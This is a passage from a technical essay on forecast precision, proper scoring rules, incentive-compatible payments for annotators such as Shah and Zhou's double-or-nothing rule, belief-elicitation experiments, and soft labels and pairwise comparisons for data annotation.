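Extreme forecasts also make a loss easier to detect. If someone correctly gives a series of events a 2 percent chance and we round it to 7.1 percent, the same kind of comparison needs about 120 events to detect the loss. For an equally large change near 50 percent, it needs about 1,500. Superforecasters may therefore seem to have more usable bins partly because they give more extreme forecasts. There is some evidence for this in the draft, where researchers also counted usable bins for each question. They could explain 61 percent of the variation in those counts using only how far the average forecast was from 50 percent and how much the forecasts varied.

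Another problem is that the researchers moved a forecast up or down at random when it fell exactly on the boundary between two levels. Any even number of levels has a boundary at 50, so with two levels a forecast of 50 became either 25 or 75, a squared rounding error of 0.0625. With ten levels, every multiple of 10 from 10 to 90 is on a boundary. A forecast of 60 became 55 or 65, a squared error of 0.0025, which is three times the average for ten levels. Since half of all forecasts were multiples of 10, someone who has never used more than eleven numbers can appear to need more than ten levels. Results for three and seven levels don't have this problem, because their boundaries fall between the round numbers.

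### "No significant loss" does not mean "no loss"

In an earlier analysis of the same project, rounding to the nearest 10 made superforecasters' scores significantly worse, but rounding to the nearest 5 did not. Other people's scores did not suffer significantly even at the nearest 10. Lewis argues that such tests were probably too weak to find the smaller losses, though some people conclude from them that the finer digits are worthless for anyone but a superforecaster. The sample sizes above support Lewis. He also points out that the measured losses grow steadily with coarser rounding and with better forecasters, as we would expect if small losses escaped detection.

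Lewis also finds the idea behind "usable bins" implausible, because it would mean that people have a small number of evenly spaced levels, that different people share the same levels, and that the number of levels grows as people become more skilled. He finds it more natural to suppose that everyone's estimates contain some error and that better forecasters' contain less.

If he is right, even a digit that someone can't reliably judge carries some information. Suppose Ana's forecasts differ from the true probabilities by 10 points of random error, and the asker has no idea how likely two events are until she puts one at 62 and the other at 66. The second event is then actually more likely about 61 percent of the time. If she had said 62 and 63, the figure would be 53 percent, and rounding both to 60 would lose that slight improvement over a coin toss.

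A forecaster who could distinguish only a few levels of probability might still have a reason to use the numbers in between. Lewis gives the example of someone who can't decide between 10 and 15 percent, leans towards 10, and says 12. Superforecasters often give such numbers. If the extra digits were only noise, this habit would worsen their scores and be one of the few things they do worse than ordinary forecasters.

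He argues that rounding a forecast that contains real information shouldn't reliably improve it, which is true if the asker makes the best possible use of the numbers. But if she takes them at face value, rounding can help, as it did with some of the overconfident forecasts near 0 and 100.

Lewis also answers the objection that the loss is too small to matter. If someone multiplies several estimates, rounding a 12 percent risk to 10 percent makes the product a sixth too low. If a decision depends on whether the risk is 10 or 12 percent, he recommends trying to improve the estimate, and using the unrounded number if there is no time for that. He accepts that precision is sometimes a waste of effort. For example, someone going into town can say she'll be back in about a quarter of an hour.

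### Would people have answered differently on a coarse scale?

Everyone in the Good Judgment Project gave numbers, and nobody was randomly assigned to a coarser scale. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge this but don't think it threatens their conclusions. They argue that an analyst can't choose the right term on an official scale without first deciding where her judgement falls between 0 and 100. They also say that an experiment would be hard to score, because someone who answers "high confidence" might mean 70 or 90 percent.

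Neither argument is conclusive. Someone can place an event between 60 and 80 percent without first choosing a number such as 63, and she might choose ranges more consistently than numbers. Rounding her numbers afterwards can't show this, because the noise is already in them. To score the ranges, researchers could tell people where each one begins and ends, then assign it either its midpoint or the frequency observed for it on an earlier set of questions.

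The results show that a scale with two or three levels would have to remove a great deal of noise to be worth using with superforecasters, whose beliefs are often close to 0 or 100. With seven levels, ordinary forecasters lose so little accuracy that a slight improvement in consistency could outweigh the loss.

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, varied the scale with language models instead of people. They had seven models answer test questions and state their confidence on scales from 0 to 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and measured how well this confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. All seven did worst on the scale from 0 to 5, and better on the scale from 0 to 20 than on the one from 0 to 100. On a measure where 1 means no information is lost, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 0.84 with 0 to 5, 0.95 with 0 to 20 and 0.92 with 0 to 100. The six main models concentrated their answers on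 a few numbers even more than people do. On the scale from 0 to 100, the three most common numbers made up at least 78 percent of each model's answers.

So changing the scale can do more than round the same answers. But the best-performing scale still had 21 options, and language models may give round numbers for reasons that don't apply to people. Part of the difference may also come from the scoring, which counted an answer as confident only if it lay above 90 or 95 percent of the scale, so only a 5 qualified on the scale from 0 to 5.

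### Adding noise instead of rounding

Rounding is an unreliable test of precision when there are few forecasts. If Ana says 75 percent and the event happens, rounding to 77 improves her score by luck. Very coarse rounding also moves every forecast to 50, which improves the score of anyone who does worse than chance. The essay *precision of sets of forecasts* therefore proposes adding random noise to the forecasts instead, and increasing it until the score becomes noticeably worse. Forecasts are precise by this test if a little noise is enough to worsen the score noticeably.

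The method adds the noise to the *log-odds* of each forecast, z = ln(p / (1 − p)), and converts the result back to a probability. This treats the ends of the scale more sensibly than adding percentage points would. Moving the log-odds by 0.5 changes a forecast of 63 percent to 51 or 74, but a forecast of 2 percent only to 1.2 or 3.3. Averaged over many repetitions, the logarithmic score of the noisy forecasts worsens smoothly as the noise increases. The method gave similar results for four sets of real forecasts, including those of the Good Judgment Project.

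Unfortunately, this procedure can't show whether the digits mean anything. In terms of log-odds, the logarithmic penalty is

ln(1 + eᶻ) − z if the event happens

ln(1 + eᶻ) if it doesn't

Noise that averages zero leaves the average log-odds, z, unchanged, so it raises both penalties by the same amount on average. For example, moving the log-odds of the 63 percent forecast up or down by 0.5 with equal probability raises the average penalty by 0.029, whether or not the event happens. The increase therefore depends only on the forecasts, not on what happened. Someone who invented all her digits would, apart from chance, get the same result as a perfect forecaster who gave the same numbers. Using the Brier score and adding the noise directly to the probabilities wouldn't distinguish them either, since the average penalty then always rises by the variance of the noise, whoever made the forecasts.

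A better test is to check whether, within a level, the events given higher numbers happen more often. Suppose a forecaster has given many events between 60 and 80 percent. If her finer distinctions are real, the events she put below 70 should happen about 65 percent of the time and those above 70 about 75 percent. We would need roughly 170 independent events in each half for a difference of that size to reach two standard errors. By the same standard, we would need nearly 19,000 events at each number to tell whether those at 63 percent happen more often than those at 62.

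## How can people be paid to report a confidence level truthfully?

An annotator who earns the same for every label has no reason to admit that she is guessing. A designer can give her one by basing her pay on both her stated confidence and whether she is right, but some obvious payment rules reward exaggeration. Suppose Ana earns one cent for each percentage point she assigned to the outcome that occurs. If she believes the bridge has a 63 percent chance of reopening and says so, she expects to earn 0.63 × 63 + 0.37 × 37 ≈ 53 cents. If she says 100 percent, she expects to earn 63 cents.

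A *proper scoring rule* is a payment whose expected value is highest when a person reports her true belief. For example, the asker could pay Ana $1 minus her Brier score. If she believes the probability is p but reports q, she expects to earn (q − p)² dollars less than if she reported p.

### Paying for a level instead of a number

When a question offers a few confidence levels, each covering a range of probabilities, the payment must make each level the best choice exactly when the respondent's belief lies in its range. Paying by Brier score does this if the levels are equally wide and each is scored as its midpoint. A respondent then expects to earn the most by picking the level whose midpoint is nearest their belief. For any belief between 60 and 80 percent, for example, that is the level with a midpoint of 70 percent.

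Paying people based on the midpoint of the level they choose doesn't work if the levels differ in width. On the official US intelligence scale, the two lowest levels run from 0 to 5 percent and from 5 to 20 percent, so their midpoints are 2.5 and 12.5. If an analyst believes the probability is 6 percent, the second level is correct, but she would expect to earn more by choosing the first because 6 is closer to 2.5. The same problem affects any belief between 5 and 7.5 percent.

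A designer can get the boundaries right by attaching a bet to each one. For a boundary at t, choosing any level above it adds 1 − t dollars to her pay if the event happens and takes away t dollars if it doesn't. Her expected gain from the bet is

p × (1 − t) − (1 − p) × t = p − t

which is positive only if her belief is above the boundary. At 6 percent, the analyst gains an average of 1 cent from the bet at 5 percent and would lose 14 cents on the bet at 20 percent, so she picks the level between them. A fixed fee can cover any losses.

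For a yes-or-no event, the designer can put the boundaries between confidence levels anywhere, but each level has to cover a single unbroken range of probabilities. Suppose the only options are "close to even" and "far from even", where "far" means below 20 or above 80 percent. The expected pay for each option is a straight-line function of the event's probability, so if "far" pays better at both 10 and 90 percent, it also pays better at 50. No payment based on the answer and the outcome can therefore get people to say truthfully whether they are sure, unless they also say which outcome they are sure of.

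Lambert and Shoham (2009), in *Eliciting truthful answers to multiple-choice questions*, worked out when suitable payments exist for events with any number of outcomes. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) gives a slightly more general form of their result: payments can reward truthful answers if and only if the ranges of belief form a *power diagram*. To make one, the designer picks a point and a weight for each answer. Each belief then belongs to the answer for which the squared distance between the belief and the answer's point, minus the answer's weight, is smallest.

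*Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation* (2017) illustrates this with sun, rain and snow. Asking which is most likely produces a power diagram, with equal weights and a point at each of the three certainties. But some divisions fail even when each answer covers a single convex range of beliefs. If a belief gives answers A and B the same average payment, and B and C the same, then A and C must also have the same. The boundaries between A, B and C must therefore meet at one point when extended, unless they are parallel. If a designer draws boundaries that do neither, no payments can make the truthful answer pay best for every belief.

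### Double or nothing

Shah and Zhou base a worker's pay on *gold-standard questions*, whose answers the designer already knows. The designer mixes them with the other questions so that workers can't tell which ones count. Their example has three gold-standard questions and a bonus that starts at 10 cents and can reach 80 cents. The bonus doubles for each correct answer, stays the same if the worker ticks "I'm not sure", and falls to zero if she gets any of the three wrong.

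Suppose a correct answer doubles a person's bonus, a wrong answer reduces it to zero, and skipping the question leaves it unchanged. If her confidence in an answer is p, giving it multiplies her expected bonus by 2p, so she should skip if p is below one half. To set a different threshold T, the designer multiplies the bonus by 1/T for a correct answer. Answering then multiplies her expected bonus by p/T, so it is worthwhile if p is above T.

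Suppose the three questions are about breeds of dog, with ten options each, and she is 90, 60 and 40 percent sure of her best answers. If she skips only the third, she expects to earn 10 × 1.8 × 1.2 = 21.6 cents. She would expect 17.3 cents if she answered all three, and 18 if she answered only the first. She doesn't know which three questions will count, but the same reasoning applies to any three.

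A threshold of one half is useless for yes-or-no questions, because workers are always at least 50 percent sure of the answer they favour. When Shah and Zhou asked workers whether photographs showed the Golden Gate Bridge, they raised the bonus by half for each correct answer, which made the threshold two thirds.

The rule also depends on the assumption that a worker's beliefs about different questions are independent. Suppose two of the gold-standard photographs show the same dog and a worker is 45 percent sure of its breed. Answering one multiplies her expected bonus by 0.9, but answering both multiplies it by 0.45 × 4 = 1.8, because she will get both right or both wrong. So she should answer both, even though her confidence is below the threshold.

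### Why one mistake costs everything

Shah and Zhou derive the seemingly harsh penalty of losing the whole bonus for one mistake from a much milder requirement, which they call *no free lunch*. A worker who answers one or more gold-standard questions, all incorrectly, must receive the minimum payment. They prove that their rule is the only one that meets this requirement and makes workers answer or skip as intended.

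The proof starts from a worker whose confidence is exactly T. She must be indifferent between answering and skipping, so for any given results on the other questions,

T × (pay if right) + (1 − T) × (pay if wrong) = pay if skipped

Suppose there are two gold-standard questions, the minimum payment is zero, and she gets the first question wrong. If she skips the second, the no-free-lunch condition means she earns nothing, so the left side of the equation must also be zero. Since neither payment can be negative, she earns nothing even if she gets the second question right. Because a wrong answer always pays nothing, a right one must pay 1/T times as much as skipping.

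Without the condition, a designer could use a gentler rule, such as 26.7 cents for each correct answer, half that for skipping and nothing for a mistake. Workers would still earn the most on average by skipping questions when their confidence was below 50 percent. But someone who guessed at random on yes-or-no questions would earn an average of 40 cents, compared with 10 cents under double or nothing. Shah and Zhou prove that double or nothing pays random guessers less than any other rule with the right incentives. They also show that a designer must pay people who skip every question, because otherwise a worker who was unsure of them all would have a reason to guess.

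Good workers can still lose their bonus. The dog-breed experiment had seven gold-standard questions, so someone who was 95 percent sure of each answer had only a 70 percent chance of keeping her bonus. Shah and Zhou think this risk averages out, because workers do tens to hundreds of short tasks a day.

### Adding a second level of confidence

With two levels of confidence, the designer has to choose more thresholds. One set (S) gives the confidence at which a worker would switch from skipping to each level if it were the only level offered. The other set (T) gives the boundaries between neighbouring options, including skipping. Suppose the designer wants workers to skip below 50 percent, choose "moderately sure" from 50 to 80 and choose "absolutely sure" above 80. Then S₁ = T₁ = 0.5 and T₂ = 0.8. Let S₂ be 2/3, so that a worker who could only skip or say "absolutely sure" would switch at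 about 67 percent.

The no-free-lunch condition now applies only to workers who chose the highest level for every gold-standard question they answered. As before, a mistake at that level reduces the bonus to zero. For a worker who is 2/3 confident to be indifferent between choosing "absolutely sure" and skipping, a correct answer at that level must multiply the bonus by 1 / (2/3) = 1.5.

For "moderately sure", let a and b be the multipliers for right and wrong answers. At 50 percent this level must be as good as skipping, and at 80 percent it must be as good as "absolutely sure":

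0.5a + 0.5b = 1

0.8a + 0.2b = 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2

The solution is a = 4/3 and b = 2/3. A worker's expected multiplier is then 1 if she skips, 2/3 + (2/3)p if she says "moderately sure" and 1.5p if she says "absolutely sure":

| Confidence | Skip | "Moderately sure" | "Absolutely sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | **1.00** | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| 50% | **1.00** | **1.00** | 0.75 |
| 60% | 1.00 | **1.07** | 0.90 |
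| 70% | 1.00 | **1.13** | 1.05 |
| 80% | 1.00 | **1.20** | **1.20** |
| 90% | 1.00 | 1.27 | **1.35** |

The best choice changes at 50 and 80 percent confidence, as the designer wanted, but choosing the wrong level costs little. A worker with 70 percent confidence who says "absolutely sure" loses about 7 percent of her expected bonus if the question counts toward the bonus. In the bridge task, 3 of the 21 photographs counted and the largest bonus was about 20 cents, so the mistake would cost her a fifth of a cent at most.

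Even a small dislike of risk could outweigh that. If a worker values money by its square root, so that four times the money is worth only twice as much to her, she should say "absolutely sure" only when she is more than 92 percent confident. Shah and Zhou show how to adjust the payments for such a worker, but the designer would have to know how she values money.

### Nine experiments on Mechanical Turk

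Shah and Zhou tested their rules between June and October 2013. Workers identified bridges, dog breeds, flags, textures and national leaders, or transcribed number plates, blurry text (in two tasks) and speech. Each of the nine tasks came in three versions, with 35 workers per version, for a total of 945 worker-tasks. In the baseline version, workers had to answer every question and earned a fixed amount for each correct answer to a gold-standard question. The second version let workers skip questions, and the third let them choose between two confidence levels. Each of these two versions used the matching payment rule.

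Workers who could skip or state their confidence made far fewer errors on the questions they answered, and answers with higher stated confidence were more often right. Average pay was similar to the baseline or lower. But skipping hard questions lowers the error rate even if nobody answers any question better, so Shah and Zhou also took majority votes among 3 to 11 workers on the five multiple-choice tasks. The version with skipping usually produced fewer wrong labels than the baseline, often at most half as many. They report this comparison only for skipping, so we can't tell from it whether a second level of confidence improves the final labels.

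Even the gain from skipping has several possible causes, because the baseline had both a different form and a different payment rule. Workers may have been more careful because they could lose the whole bonus for one mistake. They also had more to gain, since the largest bonus for the bridge photographs was about 20 cents with skipping and 15 cents in the baseline. To separate these effects, the experiments would need to give some workers the option to skip with ordinary pay, and others double-or-nothing pay without the option to skip. Because no group gave percentages, the experiments can't show that coarse answers are better than numerical ones.

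Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary. They wouldn't expect moderate changes in the payments to alter the results much, because workers dealt with each rule only briefly and for small sums. They think the exact incentives matter in the long run, once people start looking for ways to cheat. This seems right, but it also means the exact payment formula probably explains little of the improvement they measured.

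The payments also gave the confidence levels different meanings in different tasks. Judging by the multipliers, workers should have chosen the middle level when they were between about 56 and 83 percent sure for bridges, 34 and 91 percent for number plates, and 33 and 66 percent for dog breeds. Probably few workers calculated these boundaries, so a designer shouldn't assume that their answers followed them.

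### Paying people to tick every possible answer

Sometimes a worker can rule out most of the options but not all. One worker may think a big cat in a photograph is a cheetah or a leopard, and another may think it is a cheetah or a jaguar. If each can tick only one option, they may answer "leopard" and "jaguar". If they can tick every option they think possible, cheetah is the only animal that both tick.

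Shah and colleagues proved that no payment rule can guarantee that workers tick exactly the answers they think possible. For example, a worker who is certain the answer is cheetah must earn more by ticking it alone than by also ticking leopard. If she instead gives leopard a one-in-a-million chance, her expected pay for ticking only cheetah barely changes, so she still does better to leave leopard out, even though she thinks it possible.

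Shah and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that beliefs are coarse, so that a worker gives any option she thinks possible at least some minimum probability. If that minimum is 5 percent, the designer can cut the bonus by 5 percent for each extra option she ticks and pay no bonus if she misses the right answer on any gold-standard question. Ticking an option she thinks possible then costs her less, on average, than leaving it out. They prove that no other rule that works under this assumption pays as little to people who tick everything.

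If the assumption is false, workers tick only the options they find likely enough compared with the others. Suppose a worker gives cheetah 70 percent, leopard 26 percent and jaguar 4 percent. If the photograph is the only one that counts and the bonus is 80 cents, she expects 56 cents for ticking cheetah alone, 73.0 cents for ticking cheetah and leopard, and 72.2 cents for ticking all three. She therefore leaves out jaguar, even though she hasn't ruled it out. Her answer is still useful because it shows which options she takes seriously.

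The designer could lower the minimum so that people also tick options they think are less likely, but this weakens the penalty for ticking everything. With four options and three gold-standard questions, someone who ticks every box keeps 13 percent of the bonus if the minimum is 20 percent, 63 percent if it is 5 percent and 91 percent if it is 1 percent.

### Do people follow the incentives?

Attitudes to risk can also affect the numbers people report. Under the Brier-based payment, a cautious person can move her answer towards 50% to make the two possible payments more alike. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) avoids this in theory by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize. In the usual version, someone who reports a probability of q wins with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it doesn't.

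Someone who believes an event is 80 percent likely and says so has a 96 percent chance of winning if it happens and a 36 percent chance if it doesn't, or 84 percent overall. If she says 70 percent, those chances become 91 and 51 percent, and her overall chance falls only to 83 percent. If she says 50 percent, her chance is 75 percent whether or not the event happens.

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people report truthfully under this rule. They told students in Pittsburgh the chance that a computer had picked a red urn instead of a blue one, such as 8 in 10, and asked how likely it was that the urn was red. The right answer was the number they had just read, so any other answer was false. All the students learned that an accurate answer gave them the best chance of winning $8, but different groups learned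 different amounts about how the payment worked:

| What students learned about the payment | False answers | When the chance was 50% | At other chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chances of winning for each answer | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| A verbal description of how the draw worked | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% |
| No details | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% |

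Students who saw their chances of winning for each answer gave false answers about twice as often as those who got no details, and the calculator seemed to help only partly. Among students who saw the chances but had no calculator, false answers tended to err towards 50 percent. One student explained that staying at 50 guaranteed a 75 percent chance of the prize. Another group of students started with no details but saw their chances of winning after each round. Their rate of false answers rose from 21.7 percent in the first two rounds to 34.2 percent in the last two.

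In a second experiment, this distortion changed a research finding. Danz and his co-authors repeated a 2007 study by Niederle and Vesterlund, in which people added numbers and judged how well they had done against others. When participants weren't given the payment details, men rated their chance of finishing first 15 points higher than women who performed equally well. When participants were given the details, the gap was 4 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

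Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa confirmed the pull towards the centre in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, but they reanalysed the original data rather than testing new participants. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) reviewed experiments in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and concluded that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful answers.

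One alternative is the *Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism*, in which the computer draws a random number from 0 to 100 after Ana gives her probability. If the number is higher than hers, she gets a lottery ticket with that percentage chance of winning the prize. If it is lower, she wins the prize only if the bridge reopens. She does best by giving her true belief, since she then always gets the better of the two chances. But Sun (2022), in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, found that explaining these incentives also made false answers more common, because people misunderstood them.

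Researchers may not need such methods for simple questions. *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (2021) compares both with a flat fee. It found no difference in average accuracy when people had to report probabilities the researchers had given them, and the flat fee took the least time. In *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon also found that the two methods took significantly more mental effort than simply asking. These comparisons test whether people report a number they already have. They are weaker evidence on whether payment makes people think harder about a difficult question, or stops them from guessing through a long labelling task.

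Coarse questions could help because their payments can be simpler. In the original 2007 study, people guessed their rank in a group of four and won $1 if they were right. Danz and colleagues consider this easier to explain than their own rule, and it doesn't allow hedging. The 2007 study's results resembled those Danz and colleagues got without giving payment details. But nobody randomly assigned people to the two kinds of question, and a guessed rank doesn't show how sure a person is. Shah and Zhou's middle level does allow hedging, because a mistake there costs a third of the bonus instead of all of it. Their instructions also explain the payments, so workers might choose the middle level for safety, much as the students chose 50 percent.

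### When paying for confidence changes the answer

Paying people for their stated confidence can also distort the answers they choose. Pęski and Stewart (2026), in *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, describe someone who chooses an obviously wrong answer so that she can be certain it is wrong. Suppose a question has four options, one impossible and the others equally likely. She gets $1 for a right answer, plus $2 × (1 − Brier score) for her stated confidence in her answer. If she picks a plausible option and truthfully says 33 percent, she expects $0.33 + $1.56 = $1.89. If she picks the impossible one and says 0 percent, she gets $2 for sure.

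The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism avoids this because her chance of winning the prize is (1 + p²) / 2, which rises with her confidence in the answer she picked. With a $2 prize, she would expect $1.44 for picking a plausible option and $1 for picking the impossible one. Shah and Zhou's rule also avoids it, since a mistake never raises the bonus.

Paying for other beliefs about a person's own performance can change the performance. Pęski and Stewart show that if people are paid for each correct answer on a test and then asked how likely their score is to be above some cutoff, no payment for that single number can get them to report it truthfully without also giving them a reason to change their test answers. In the 2007 study, someone who expected to lose a tournament could do badly on purpose and win the $1 by guessing that she came last. *How to Ask for Belief Statistics without Distortion?*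 (2026) shows that adding suitable questions lets a researcher pay for any such belief without distorting the original choice. The person then has to answer more questions and understand a more complicated payment rule.

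## How should annotators be asked for their judgements?

A designer has to decide what annotators should report before setting any payment. If they sort photographs into trucks and cars, she may want to know how sure they are of each label. If they judge online comments for toxicity, she may want to know how toxic each comment is. If they help train a chatbot, she may only need to know which of two replies is better.

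An annotator's doubt is easy to confuse with the strength of the quality she is rating. On a form with only "toxicity, 0 to 100", she may answer 50 because she is certain that a comment is moderately toxic, or because she can't tell whether it is extremely toxic or harmless.

### Doubt about a label

A *hard label* names one class, while a *soft label* spreads probability over several, such as 70 percent truck, 20 percent car and 10 percent anything else. A model trained on the hard label "truck" has the lowest average logarithmic penalty when it gives trucks 100 percent, whereas a model trained on this soft label has the lowest penalty when it gives them 70 percent.

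The usual way to make soft labels is to collect one hard label from each of many people and count them. For CIFAR-10H, a set of small, blurry photographs, researchers collected about 51 labels per image. But counting misses doubt that everyone shares. If all 51 people think an image is 51 percent likely to show a truck and 49 percent likely to show a car, they all answer "truck", and the soft label becomes 100 percent truck.

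Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, asked each person directly how uncertain they were. They recruited 248 people to label 1,000 of the same images, mostly ones that the earlier labellers had disagreed on. Each person gave the most likely class and its probability, could add a second class with its probability, and ticked any classes that the image definitely didn't show. About six people judged each image.

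The researchers then trained image classifiers with 900 of these labels, plus ordinary hard labels for 6,100 other images. The table shows the classifiers' average logarithmic penalty on new images, where lower is better. The time in the last row is 51 people times the 1.8 seconds a hard label typically took.

| Labels for the 900 images | People per image | Estimated time per image | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
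| Two classes with probabilities, and exclusions | 6 | 192 s | 1.281 |
| Two classes with probabilities | 6 | 154 s | 1.287 |
| Two classes without probabilities | 6 | 77 s | 1.300 |
| One hard label from each person | 51 | 92 s | 1.293 |

With the dataset's original hard labels, the penalty was about 2.03, so all of these soft labels were a large improvement. The differences between the four rows are much smaller than their margins of error (0.06 to 0.10). Six people's soft labels worked about as well as 51 people's hard labels, but took twice as much time in total.

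Collins and colleagues conclude that probabilities are more useful than just the names of the two most likely classes, but their evidence is weak. When they tested the classifiers on their own soft labels, adding probabilities alone lowered the penalty only from 2.448 to 2.437. Using all the information lowered it to 2.355, so most of the gain came from the exclusions. The short form is also hypothetical, because the researchers discarded numbers that people had already given. They estimated the short form's time by assuming that each of the five inputs took a fifth of the 32 seconds.

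Asking for probabilities makes more sense when annotators are scarce. With only one person per image, classifiers trained on soft labels had a much lower loss on images altered to cause errors (12.6, against 19.2 with hard labels). A designer who can hire any number of people could collect about 18 hard labels in the time one soft label takes, but a designer who needs specialist doctors may not have that option. In simulations for *Learning with Confidence*, soft labels were most useful when there were few examples or one class was rare, as is common in medicine.

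### Collecting numbers and training on their order

In *Learning classification models with soft label information*, Quang Nguyen, Hamed Valizadegan and Milos Hauskrecht reasoned that stating a confidence level adds little work for an annotator who already has to read a long patient record. They asked three experts in clinical pharmacy to review 377 patient cases for a dangerous immune reaction to the drug heparin. For each case, an expert gave a number from 0 to 100 for how strongly the evidence pointed to a risk, then chose one of four levels, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", to rate the claim that the case deserved an alert.

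The researchers trained models to predict whether the expert would agree with an alert, weakly or strongly. One method fitted the numbers directly. Another used the yes-or-no answers and the order of the numbers. If an expert gave one patient 60 and another 20, this second method penalised the model for ranking the second patient higher, but the penalty would have been the same if the second number had been 55. The researchers also applied this second method to the four levels.

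The results below show the percentage of the time that a model ranked a case that deserved an alert above one that didn't. Guessing would score 50%.

| Expert and number of training cases | Yes or no only | Numbers fitted directly | Yes or no, plus order of numbers | Yes or no, plus order of levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1, 40 cases | 68.9 | 60.0 | 75.9 | 78.7 |
| Expert 2, 40 cases | 56.6 | 58.9 | 67.7 | 73.8 |
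| Expert 3, 40 cases | 70.3 | 53.7 | 71.8 | 76.5 |
| Expert 1, 250 cases | 78.3 | 70.1 | 80.8 | 80.7 |
| Expert 2, 250 cases | 81.1 | 72.9 | 81.6 | 83.9 |
| Expert 3, 250 cases | 79.0 | 58.6 | 80.8 | 81.9 |

Training a model to reproduce the experts' numbers usually worked worse than ignoring the numbers. The third expert gave an average of 48 to cases that deserved an alert and 39 to cases that didn't, with a lot of overlap, so a model trained to reproduce those numbers learned little about which cases deserved one. The order of the numbers was still useful, especially when there were few cases. Part of the advantage of using the order may come from the yes-or-no answers, though, since the method that reproduced the numbers used those answers only to set a cutoff.

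The last column is some of the best evidence for asking experts coarse questions, because the same people judged the same cases with both levels and numbers. But the comparison is biased towards the levels, because the yes-or-no answer that the models had to predict was taken from the level the expert chose, while the number answered a slightly different question. The experts also used "strongly agree" only 4 times in 1,131 judgements, so in practice they used three levels.

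Xue and Hauskrecht (2016), in *Learning of Classification Models from Noisy Soft-Labels*, sorted the numbers into bins before training. Their model has to put each case on the correct side of every boundary between bins, but it doesn't have to order the cases within a bin. This drops the distinctions that noise is most likely to have reversed, such as 62 versus 63. It also saves computation. Ordering every pair among 250 cases gives 31,125 conditions to satisfy, while six bins have five boundaries and give only 1,250. They set the number of bins to the cube root of the number of cases, rounded down, so more data allows finer distinctions.

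One test of this used house data, treating each house's attractiveness as a probability and adding random noise of 10 or 30 percent. The binned model still performed well, while a model fitted directly to the probabilities became much worse. The benefit of binning is less clear with the real experts. With 40 cases, a version with five bins did 2 to 4 points worse than the full order. With 250 cases, it did better for one expert and worse for the other two.

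A designer who has collected numbers can also try grouping them into levels and keep whichever version works better. If the form had only five boxes, she can't recover the numbers. Xue and Hauskrecht, in *Active Learning of Classification Models with Likert-Scale Feedback*, nevertheless recommend asking for levels, arguing that they are less noisy. In their experiment, four-level answers from three experts trained better models than yes-or-no answers did, but they didn't compare levels with numbers. They improved the results further by asking next about the case whose answer they expected to change the model's predictions most.

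Researchers can also keep noisy numbers but trust them less where experts disagree. *Capturing expert uncertainty* does this for seismic signals from volcanoes. Experts score how well a signal fits each class on a continuous scale from −1 to 1, and the researchers multiply the average by a measure of how reliably the experts agree on that class. An average of 0.8 becomes 0.72 if the reliability is 0.9, but only 0.24 if it is 0.3, which is much closer to neutral.

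### The strength of a quality

Designers often measure toxicity by asking several people whether a comment is toxic and taking the majority answer. *Crowdsourcing Subjective Annotations Using Pairwise Comparisons Reduces Bias and Error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2023) explains why this can go wrong even if people perceive a comment in the same way. In the paper's model, each person adds up a comment's features, such as profanity, using personal weights, and calls the comment toxic if the total is above a personal threshold. If two people both reach a total of 0.3, someone with a threshold of 0 will call the comment toxic, but someone with a threshold above 0.3 won't. Their thresholds don't matter if they instead say which of two comments is more toxic.

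To turn comparisons into a scale, Narimanzadeh and her co-authors use the *Elo system*, which chess players use for ratings. Every comment starts at zero, and each comparison is a match. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the system expects A to win with probability

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

After the match, A's rating changes by k × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and B's changes by the same amount in the other direction. Suppose k is 32 and A is 200 points ahead, so E is 0.76. A gains 8 points if annotators find A more toxic, while B gains 24 if they find B more toxic.

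In simulations, comparisons classified comments more accurately than majority votes in most conditions where people differed, and they were less affected by workers who answered at random. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grew in proportion to N log N, where N is the number of comments. Doubling the comments from 1,000 to 2,000 would therefore take about 2.2 times as many comparisons.

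Neither method removes a prejudice that annotators share, but majority voting can magnify it. Suppose 50 percent of people would call a harmless comment toxic, but 60 percent do so when it mentions a minority group. A majority of five random annotators will then call the comment that mentions the group toxic 68 percent of the time.

The simulations favoured comparisons in one respect, because the true dividing line between toxic and harmless lay at the average comment, which is where Elo ratings put it. On a forum where 5 percent of comments are toxic, a designer who treated every comment with a positive rating as toxic would label about half of all comments toxic. She could fix this by asking a few people "is this toxic?" about comments at different points in the ranking, to find where they start to say yes.

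Majority voting is also a weak baseline, because it treats a three-to-two vote the same as a five-to-nothing vote. The share of votes would be a better measure of how toxic a comment is, and it requires no extra annotation. Differences between people's thresholds even make the share more informative, since a more toxic comment exceeds more of them.

### A thousand answers about a hundred items

Suppose a designer has 100 items and can collect 1,000 answers. She can ask for ten scores per item or for 1,000 pairwise comparisons, with each item appearing in 20. If a single score has noise with standard deviation σ, the average of ten has a standard error of 0.32σ.

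The error from comparisons depends on how noisy they are and how far apart the items lie. We can estimate both from the Mechanical Turk experiments of Shah and his colleagues. Let e be the error rate when people compare, and let z be the number of standard deviations that gives this error rate on a normal curve. Let z′ be the same for numbers converted into comparisons. If we again treat all pairs in a task as equally far apart, one comparison is worth about

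φ(z)² × z² / ( e × (1 − e) × z′² )

scores, where φ is the height of the normal curve. For piano notes, e is 20 percent and z is 0.84, while converted numbers were wrong 31 percent of the time, so z′ is 0.50. One comparison is then worth about 1.4 scores.

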